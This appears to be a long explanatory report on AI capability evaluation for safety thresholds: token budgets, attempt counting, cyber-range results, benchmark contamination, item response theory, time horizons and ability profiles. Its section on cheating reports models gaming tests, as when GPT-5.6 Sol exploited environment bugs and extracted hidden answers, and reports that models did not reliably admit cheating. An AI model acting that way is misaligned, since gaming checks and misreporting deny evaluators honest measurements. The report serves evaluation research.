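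On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, ten times the usual budget added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge across many subjects, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. Both gains varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, nearly doubling the already generous usual limit added only 0.3 points. HealthBench, a set of medical questions, also gained about 0.3 points, even though its usual budget is tiny. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that the gains differ because extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and little where it gets no useful feedback.

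Raising the token cap has a large effect on cybersecurity tasks, which provide plenty of feedback. AISI estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At 80% reliability, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

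The number of tokens a task needs is roughly proportional to the time it would take a person, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, requires a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with a limit of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported a success rate of zero for models that could complete the whole attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

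Newer models also make better use of a large token budget than older ones, so a low cap understates progress as well as ability. Over the past year, AISI's trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

According to a note on metrics from METR (2026), evaluators can report the score alone if extra spending barely changes it, but the measure has to take spending into account if the score changes a lot. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of score against tokens. The high-token end indicates what a well-funded group could achieve, and the low-token end what someone with little money could. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the last score is a lower bound on what the system can score.

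A flat curve also needs interpretation. On The Last Ones, two models' scores levelled off before the cap of 100 million tokens, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability and Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

### How many attempts to count

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and its attempts are independent. The probability that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. One evaluator could therefore report 10% and another 65% for the same model, because the first measures success on a single try and the second measures at least one success in ten.

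Published results include both average success rates and the share of tasks solved at least once in several attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of challenges and at least one success on 20 of the 22 challenges in another. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a score from OpenAI of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of analysing compiled software. A reader can't compare that score with another model's single-attempt score.

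A reader cannot work out the share of tasks a model would solve in ten attempts from its average success rate per attempt, because the average does not show which tasks the model solves reliably. A model that averages 10% per attempt could solve anywhere from 10% to about 65% of the tasks if given ten attempts at each. The evaluator has to publish results for each task so that readers can convert between the two scores.

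McFadyen and colleagues count a task as "unlocked" if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, which screens out most lucky successes. A model with a 10% chance of solving the task on each run would pass about 8% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would pass about 81% of the time. The rule suits a study of dependable progress, but it would be a poor way to look for a catastrophic ability that the model shows only rarely.

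OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability, which the company restated when it announced its concerns about Astra, describes what a model "can" do without human intervention but gives no success rate or number of attempts. The right success measure for a capability threshold depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the person misusing the model. Someone searching for flaws in software on their own computer can fail a thousand times unnoticed, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success within an affordable budget. If each attempt costs $100 and succeeds 10% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average, which would deter hardly anyone. An intruder in a monitored network may get only one try before the defenders respond, so the single-attempt success rate is the better guide there.

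Scoring a model on the best of several attempts also makes sense only if someone can recognise the best one. A user who receives ten laboratory procedures, nine of which would fail, still has to find out which one works. McFadyen and colleagues normally gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A threshold for biology should therefore give less weight to the best of many attempts than a threshold for hacking, where success is usually obvious.

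### Sampling error on AISI's network ranges

AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out an entire attack without help. Each run is expensive, so AISI typically runs a model ten times. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range called The Last Ones, finishing in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps.

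Three in ten is 30%, but models with quite different true rates could produce the same count. If the true rate were 6.7%, only 2.5% of such tests would give three or more completions, and if it were 65%, only 2.5% would give three or fewer. The rates between these limits form a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. Heron's 62% comes from 200 exercises, so its interval is much narrower, at about 55% to 69%.

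AISI later tested a newer *checkpoint*, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The earlier checkpoint had finished three, but if the two were equally able and chance alone had divided the nine completions between them, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time. Other evidence favours the newer checkpoint, which also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in three of ten attempts. For GPT-5.5, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported two completions of The Last Ones in ten attempts, and Help Net Security later reported three, a difference too small to be meaningful.

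Counting completed steps instead of complete attacks gets more information from each run. If only complete attacks count, an attempt that fails at step 31 scores the same zero as one that fails at step 2, although it comes much closer to success. But a threshold usually concerns the whole attack, such as stealing a database, and completing 22 of 32 steps doesn't meet that kind of threshold.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones and nearly completed the simulation on average. AISI therefore needed a harder test, and in early December it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Sol failed every attempt. Of the newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6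 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, which AISI reasonably excluded.

If a system succeeds in all 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 74% to 100%. The sampling error hardly matters here, because even a 74% success rate would not reassure anyone. The time and cost per run are more informative. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

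The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve performance. But the task was also easier than AISI intended or than an attacker would find it, because a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than planned, one built-in Windows protection was off, and no human defenders were watching. The result is therefore a floor only for what the models can do on this range. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

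More runs on Zero Energy would narrow its interval, but AISI would have to build more networks to learn how much success varies from one network to another.

### What to do when a model cheats

A scorer has to decide whether a success counts, and for some models this decision now matters more than anything else in the test. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon for software tasks at 50% reliability, Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness.

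METR calculated the result from the same runs in three ways, and the estimates differed more than twentyfold. When it counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

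Each of these ways of handling a cheating attempt has a defect. Scoring it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model may also have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring it as a success credits the model with software work it didn't do. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high horizon, which explains the very wide interval. Evaluators would do better to fix the loophole and run the task again.

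METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that Sol falls short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests and found that every model it examined, including Sol, had tried it. The Decoder gives the rates, which range from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), with Sol at 12.6%. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and they didn't reliably admit it when asked, so evaluators need monitoring that doesn't depend on a model's own account. Cheating further complicates scoring in cybersecurity, because a model that breaks the test environment has demonstrated a real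 hacking skill, though not the one the test was meant to measure.

### Contaminated and faulty test items

Test items can be unsound. An item is *contaminated* if it or its solution was in a model's training data, and the model may then succeed from memory. An item is faulty if its scoring program rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones.

SWE-bench Verified was for years a standard test of programming ability. It consists of 500 real software issues, and a model passes if its fix satisfies a set of automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 issues that models most often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had checks that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September the research organisation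 Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

These 82 items make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every issue correctly but always failed the faulty checks would score about 84%. A model that had memorised the original programmers' fixes could score higher, because those fixes pass the checks. Contamination and faulty items push the average in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out, because together they favour models that have memorised more fixes over models that are better at programming. The audit also concentrated on items that models fail, so it was better suited to finding correct answers marked wrong than wrong answers marked right.

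Faulty items can also make a model seem to have reached the limit of its ability. McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger token budget barely raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Scores can level off because the model has reached its limit or because the checks on the remaining items reject any answer it could reasonably give. More computing won't distinguish the two explanations, so somebody has to examine the failed items by hand.

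The surest protection against contamination is a new, unpublished test. Zero Energy was new, and the models worked on it without internet access, so leaked solutions probably don't explain their success. But new tests take a long time to produce and can quickly stop being useful. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

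## From scores to scales and ability profiles

A score depends on the test as well as the system. If Heron's 200 exercises had been harder, Heron would have scored less than 62% with the same ability. An evaluator has to separate a system's ability from the test's difficulty to compare systems that took different tests, or to compare one system with a capability threshold.

### Item response theory

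Educational testers met this problem long ago, because students sit different exams. Their solution, *item response theory*, puts the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question, or *item*, on the same scale. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a system succeeds on an item is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1, a system one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a system one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. If a is 2, those figures become 88% and 12%. If a is close to 0, strong and weak systems do about equally well, and the item provides almost no information about either.

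Evaluators estimate all these numbers from a table of which systems solved which items. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most probable. An item gets a high difficulty if only systems that do well on other items can solve it, and a system gets a high ability if it solves difficult items. Abilities and difficulties therefore depend on each other, but the computer can estimate them together because it has many more results than unknowns. A table of 50 systems and 1,000 items, for example, contains 50,000 results from which to estimate 2,050 numbers.

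The estimates can also expose bad items. If weaker systems solve an item more often than stronger ones, its estimated discrimination is negative, which is a reason to check the answer key. But an item that rejects every correct solution looks the same as a very difficult one, so the estimates don't expose it.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves θ − b, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Doubling them all while halving every a also leaves the predictions unchanged. An ability of 1.3 has no meaning until someone fixes two reference points or ties the scale to something outside the test. Even so, Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that AI evaluation needs a theory of this kind, because a model's average accuracy reveals little about why it succeeds or how its abilities generalise beyond the test.

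### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Each model has a single capability score, which replaces θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI compares the capability and difficulty numbers to the Elo ratings of chess players and chess puzzles. The slope measures how quickly a benchmark goes from nearly unsolved to nearly solved as models improve.

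The index can compare models that share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1 per point, and model C scores 73% on one and 27% on the other. At that slope, a model scores 73% when it is ten points above a benchmark's difficulty and 27% when it is ten points below. The benchmark on which C scored 27% must therefore be 20 points harder. Model A took only the easier benchmark and scored 27%, so it is 20 points below C. Model B took only the harder one and scored 73%, so it is 20 points above C and 40 points above A.

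If we call A's level 130 and C's level 150, B is at 170. Epoch AI sets its actual scale the same way, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says it may revisit these calibration points. The scale has no maximum. The full calculation uses Bayesian modelling to estimate all the numbers together, with their uncertainty, but it still relies on overlaps between tests. If C had memorised part of the harder benchmark, that benchmark would look easier than it is, and B's estimated capability would be too low.

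*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses the scale to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations, which might occur if AI systems automated AI research. This could help in applying a threshold such as Anthropic's, which depends partly on the rate of AI progress. Whether the rate has doubled depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because a different shape would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The choice of zero and unit doesn't affect the result.

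An overall index is less useful for thresholds in particular fields. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. For example, a model that could only design dangerous proteins would score low.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The ECI infers difficulty from the models' own results. METR instead measures it by how long a task takes skilled people, and for each model it fits a logistic curve of the same shape:

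P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. Because the formula uses logarithms, the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten hours to twenty.

Any two points on such a curve determine the rest of it. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%. The odds of success are therefore 1 to 1 at 289 minutes and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or about 3.42 doublings. The odds fall by a factor of four over that range, so each doubling divides them by about 1.5, which gives a β of 0.41. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than 289 minutes, so the odds of success on it are 1.5 raised to the power 2.27, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a chance of about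 71%.

A panel that has to compare a system with a threshold usually wants one number rather than a curve. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* gives a rule for obtaining it. The evaluator first picks a success rate, such as 10%, then groups tasks by difficulty, runs each task several times, and plots the success rate at each difficulty. The system's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses the chosen rate.

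The choice of success rate makes a very large difference. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 crosses 99% at tasks that take a person about seven seconds, 80% at 27 minutes, 50% at nearly five hours and, if extended, 10% at about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The 99% and 10% figures depend heavily on the assumption that success follows a logistic curve. Test faults can also distort them. If a broken tool makes a system fail a few very short tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the task length at which it crosses 10% can rise even though the system's results got worse.

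METR's approach requires timing people on the tasks, which *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes as costly, noisy and hard to extend across benchmarks. *BRIDGE* estimates task difficulty from models' results, using the two-parameter formula, and then ties that scale to human completion times. An evaluator can then estimate how long people would need for a task that nobody has timed. This works only to the extent that tasks that are harder for models also take people longer.

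### Same score, different strengths

Suppose Heron and two other invented models, Egret and Plover, take a test with 50 tasks on finding flaws in software and 50 on writing messages that trick employees into revealing passwords. Each solves 60 tasks.

| Model | Finding flaws | Tricking employees | Overall score | Chance of completing an attack that needs one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 90% | 30% | 60% | 27% |
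| Egret | 30% | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Plover | 60% | 60% | 60% | 36% |

If the tasks are equally hard and discriminating, a scale that gives each system a single ability score puts all three at the same level. But Heron is the most dangerous if an attacker only needs to find a flaw, and Egret is the most dangerous if an attacker only needs a password. If the attack requires both, Plover is the most dangerous, assuming that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the other.

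Irregular points out that, in threat models, attackers can usually carry out a threat through several different combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements. A system poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one combination. An evaluator therefore needs a level for each capability, because an average doesn't show whether a system meets every requirement of any combination.

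Reporting a separate percentage for each area only partly solves the problem, because the tasks in one area may be easier than those in another. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the high score* that a system that scores 30% in one area and 80% in another isn't necessarily better at the second. Their alternative, a statistical method called Measurement Layouts, infers a level for each ability from the demands of each task and the system's results.

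They applied it to a contest in which 23 teams entered AI agents in social games, such as ones where players must share resources or follow a convention. Some lower-scoring entries turned out to have stronger cooperative abilities than higher-scoring ones, so the contest ranking was misleading as a ranking of cooperative ability. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation, and the contest's organisers had reported that the winner used a strategy hard-coded for particular environments.

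### How many abilities do benchmarks measure?

A single index works well only if models that are strong in one area tend to be strong in others. *Factor analysis* checks this by looking for a few underlying quantities, or factors, that account for the correlations between benchmark scores. If one general factor accounts for most of the variation, one number summarises a model fairly well.

How much a general factor explains depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose ten benchmarks all correlate with one another to the same degree, r. Principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that explains the most variation, which in this case is (1 + 9r)/10 of the total. If the sample runs from small, old models to large, new ones, r might be 0.7, because the newer models do better at nearly everything, and the weighted sum explains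 73% of the variation. If the sample contains only one year's leading models, r might be 0.3, and the figure drops to 37%. Safety evaluators mostly compare leading models, so a large general factor in a broad sample can make them overconfident about a single index.

Epoch AI found a second component in benchmark scores and called it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. The name suggests that models with the same general capability still differ in a consistent way, with Claude models towards one end. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* cites this as a sign that scores have more than one dimension even among AI models. A single scale is even less plausible when people are included, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. The paper therefore models each test-taker, human or AI, as having four abilities instead of one.

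Researchers don't agree on what the factors are. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that two factor analyses of language models, by Burnell and colleagues and by Ilić and Gignac, found different factors a few months apart. Human populations are stable enough for such factors to last, but developers replace AI models every few months. A capability threshold based on a factor could therefore shift whenever new models join the sample, even if the model being assessed hasn't changed.

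### Rating what each item demands

Ordinary item response theory has the same weakness, and it also can't forecast success on an item that no system has tried, because the item's difficulty hasn't been estimated. Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by rating the demands of each item. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates one kind of demand from 0 to 5 or more, with a description and three examples for every level.

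Eleven of the rubrics cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, which matters because a model may solve a familiar item from memory. *Volume* is based on how long the item takes. A separate rating, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess will fail, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

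One example is a well-known psychological test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. A person who understands false beliefs knows that Sally will look for the marble in the basket. An item like this might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Roughly one person in ten could solve an item at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and one in a thousand at level 4. Zhou and colleagues used this rule of thumb to make a 4 on one scale comparable with a 4 on another, but they haven't calibrated the levels by testing large numbers of people.

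OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. The team calls this collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything over 0.7 counts as good. Raters from outside the project might agree with GPT-4o less.

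The volume scale is a reason to be cautious about time horizons. It increases with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, and METR measures difficulty in almost exactly the same way. Zhou and colleagues, however, treat volume as a distraction from ability. Ten simple additions take ten times as long as one but require no better arithmetic. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. If the aim is to measure arithmetic, the longer item understates the model's ability. But many dangerous tasks consist of long sequences of steps, so evaluators also need to know whether a model can avoid errors throughout.

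### From demands to an ability profile

An *ability profile* lists a system's level on each of the 18 scales. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, for instance, Zhou and colleagues use only items on which no other demand exceeds the demand for that knowledge. They calculate the model's success rate at each level, fit a logistic curve, and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 therefore has a 50% chance of success on items at level 4, and its chance falls as the level rises.

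On the science items, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 62% and had an ability of 4.3. If an evaluator added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Ability in this sense describes the model, whereas the score also depends on how many hard items the test contains.

An evaluator can predict whether a system will succeed at a task by comparing the system's ability profile with the task's demand ratings. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) across four abilities, and a task has the demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system exceeds three of the demands, and its abilities total 9 against total demands of 5. But its second ability is at level 2 and the task requires 4, so the prediction is failure. If we apply the formula from item response theory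 with a discrimination of 1.5, the chance of success on that demand alone is about 5%. The comparison also suggests that raising the second ability to 4 or more would help, while raising the third would make no difference.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, the revised version by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, applies this reasoning to a real model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B. The model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark where a typical item demands only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, respectively. It scored 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 or 5. Someone who saw only one of these scores might be misled into concluding that the model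 can reason, or that it can't.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers say they do. A good benchmark for an ability should contain a wide range of demands on that ability and low demands on others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to measure medical calculation, but success on it depends largely on whether a model can find the relevant details in the text it receives.

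Across the profiles of the 15 tested models, larger models knew more, and models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics. These reasoning models were also better at understanding other minds, though that result comes from only about 300 test items.

### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well the ratings forecast success on individual items. For each of the 15 models, they trained a *random forest*, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would solve it. They compared it with two programs that didn't use the ratings. One was a random forest given a numerical summary of the item's words. The other was a version of Llama with eight billion weights, trained to make the prediction from the item's full text.

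Each program was measured by how often it gave a higher chance of success to an item the model solved than to one the model failed. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect prediction would score 1. A program that used only the model's average score would also get 0.5, because it would give every item the same chance.

| Items to predict | Random forest with demand ratings | Random forest with word summary | Trained Llama |
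|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

These are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the trained Llama, though they needed a tiny fraction of the computing once GPT-4o had produced them. The ratings did have an advantage on unfamiliar material. On new benchmarks, the word summary was slightly worse than guessing, presumably because the associations it had learned between words and difficulty held only in the old benchmarks.

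On new benchmarks, the chances of success predicted from the ratings were also closer to the actual success rates. They were off by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the trained Llama.

The averages don't show how little the ratings improved on the trained Llama for OpenAI's o1, the model most like today's leading systems. On new benchmarks, the ratings achieved 0.710 for o1, a reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15, and the trained Llama achieved 0.704. For GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, the figures were 0.826 and 0.740. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that ADeLe has too few very hard items and too little variety. They expect a broader collection to improve the predictions, which is plausible but untested.

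GPT-4o had the most predictable results of any model, and it also rated the items. Its ratings probably don't explain the predictability, because the two programs that didn't use them also predicted GPT-4o's results most accurately. A more likely cause is that the researchers discarded about 12% of the items because two automatic graders disagreed, or were unsure, about whether GPT-4o's answer was correct.

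The random forest behind the table's figures learned from each model's successes and failures on thousands of rated items, not from its ability profile. It could pick up patterns missing from the profile's 18 summary numbers. An evaluator who can only compare a published profile with a task's demands should expect less accurate predictions than the table reports.

The journal version gives the same results for new tasks and benchmarks as the preprint. It also reports that ratings from another model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o's and led to similarly good predictions. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular rater, although it still relies on language models.

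### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues applied the rating method to jobs in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). Three of the five researchers had also worked on ADeLe, so the study is an extension rather than an independent replication. It uses a different set of 18 abilities, including memory, planning and control, understanding of objects and space, and communication.

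The team explains the purpose with the example of a high jumper. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts is of little use unless we also know how high the bars were. But if she reliably clears two metres and no more, we can predict that she will fail at three.

Nobody can directly check whether a real AI model's estimated profile is correct, because its true abilities are unknown. Prunty and colleagues therefore tested their method on synthetic agents, which are simulated test-takers whose abilities the researchers set themselves. They report that the method recovered those abilities from the agents' results alone, which would mean the calculation is sound. ADeLe's prediction tests don't provide this check. However, simulated agents behave as their designers specify. A real model might solve a reasoning item from memory, and its estimated reasoning ability would then be too high even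 if the calculation was perfect.

The researchers profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability was to their work. The systems' levels varied more between abilities than between developers' models. The employees' answers were fairly similar across activities, with a common core of important abilities.

Rating every task in a job would take too long, so the workplace study, unlike ADeLe, asked employees how much each ability matters to the job rather than what level of it the job requires. The resulting scores can help a company choose which systems to try out, which is the only use the researchers recommend. The scores can't show that a system crosses a capability threshold, because a threshold is a required level, which the employees didn't judge.

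### When a test reaches its ceiling

Scales and profiles depend on the quality of the test items, and items that are too easy can't separate strong systems reliably. Suppose every item on a test has the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1. A system one unit below that difficulty scores 27%, and a system one unit above it scores 73%. Systems three and five units above it score 95% and 99%. Both pairs are two units apart in ability, but the score gap is 46 points for the first pair and 4 for the second. A handful of faulty items could completely hide the smaller gap.

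The uncertainty of an ability estimate also grows near the ceiling. For a test with N such items, the standard error is roughly 1/√(N × P × (1 − P)), where P is the system's success rate. With 100 items, the standard error is 0.2 units for a system that succeeds half the time and 1.0 units for one that succeeds 99% of the time.

Test designers therefore have to choose the ability levels at which their items will be most informative. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* describes this as a trade-off between sensitivity and range. If all the items are about equally difficult, the test is very sensitive to differences near that level but detects little elsewhere. If the difficulties vary widely, the test covers more levels but has fewer items at each, so the results are noisier. Adding items improves sensitivity everywhere. A test for one capability threshold should have most of its items near that threshold,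 whereas a test for tracking progress over several years needs a wide range of difficulties.

METR says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit that also affects its disputed figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model solves nearly all the tasks up to that length, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200, and only longer tasks could show which. For the same reason, METR can't confirm the estimate above of 206 hours at 10% reliability for Claude Opus 4.5, although it can be calculated from the curve.

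ADeLe also has a ceiling, although Zhou and colleagues say its scales don't saturate. The scales have no upper limit, but the collection has very few good items above level 5, and the best models still solve many items at that level. Some models have estimated abilities above 5 only because the fitted curve extends beyond the data. To make the curve come down at all, the researchers added an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and gave it half the total weight in the fit. This is a reasonable way to draw a curve, but it means the highest ability estimates depend partly on an assumption about items that don't exist.

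The preprint proposes a further rubric for levels 5 to 10, which raters would apply only to items already at the top of the existing scale. By the rule of thumb, about one person in a billion could solve an item at level 10. That is around eight people alive today, and nobody could find them to check the rating. Human time is also hard to use to measure difficulty at the top of the scale, because METR would have to pay someone to spend six months on a six-month task to measure it directly.

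## Assigning a category when the evidence is incomplete

A review panel has to choose a category even when the ability estimate is uncertain, because an unclassified system is released with the same safeguards as a harmless one. For example, Heron's developer has never let Heron attack a real company, but it still has to decide whether Heron could break into a defended company network without human help.

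In a *rule-in*, the panel concludes that the system is above the threshold because it has done something about as hard as the threshold describes. In a *rule-out*, the panel concludes that the system is below the threshold because it has failed at something easier that the dangerous ability would require. If neither argument works, the panel can make a *precautionary classification*, treating the system as above the threshold because the evidence can't show that it is below.

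### What each argument assumes

Suppose Heron breaks into three simulated networks that security consultants consider as well defended as a typical company's. A rule-in based on this result assumes that the consultants are right, that Heron succeeded without cheating or help, and that it succeeds often and cheaply enough to be useful to an attacker. Evaluators can check for cheating by reading the transcripts and measure reliability by running more attempts. The comparison with real companies is harder to check. For example, AISI's Zero Energy network had no human defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could beat a security team that responds.

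Suppose that Heron can't map a simulated network of ten machines. An intruder looking for one database among hundreds of machines has to map the network, so Heron seems well below the threshold. To conclude this, we have to assume that mapping is necessary, and that Heron failed because it lacks the skill rather than because of a bad prompt or a small token budget. We also have to assume that nobody will fix the weakness before the next assessment, perhaps by connecting Heron to an ordinary network scanner.

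A rule-out must also cover every route to the harm, whereas a rule-in needs only one. If there are three routes and the panel is 95% sure of each exclusion, there is still a 14% chance that at least one route is open, assuming the panel's errors are independent.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) calls the argument from failure an inability argument. Developers who can't make it have to accept that the system could cause harm and argue instead that controls will contain it, that it will behave well, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for inability arguments about cyber attacks. A developer lists the ways a system could cause serious harm, derives test tasks from each one, specifies the conditions under which evaluators will run those tasks, and connects the results to the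 claim that the risk is acceptable. A critic can then challenge one step, such as the claim that a system that fails a particular task can't carry out a particular attack, without disputing the whole assessment.

Developers can also conclude that a system is below a capability threshold by comparing it with an earlier one. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests comparing a new model with a reference model to see whether general capability has changed materially. If the reference model was below the threshold and the new one is no more capable, the new one is below it too. The comparison needs a fixed reference because small gains add up. If each model is 5% more capable than its predecessor, no single step looks significant, but the tenth successor is 63% more capable than the original.

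The same report lists as an open question how much evidence is needed to establish that a model has crossed a threshold. It also notes that many thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help for attackers, which leaves developers to judge how much help qualifies.

### When precaution is worth its cost

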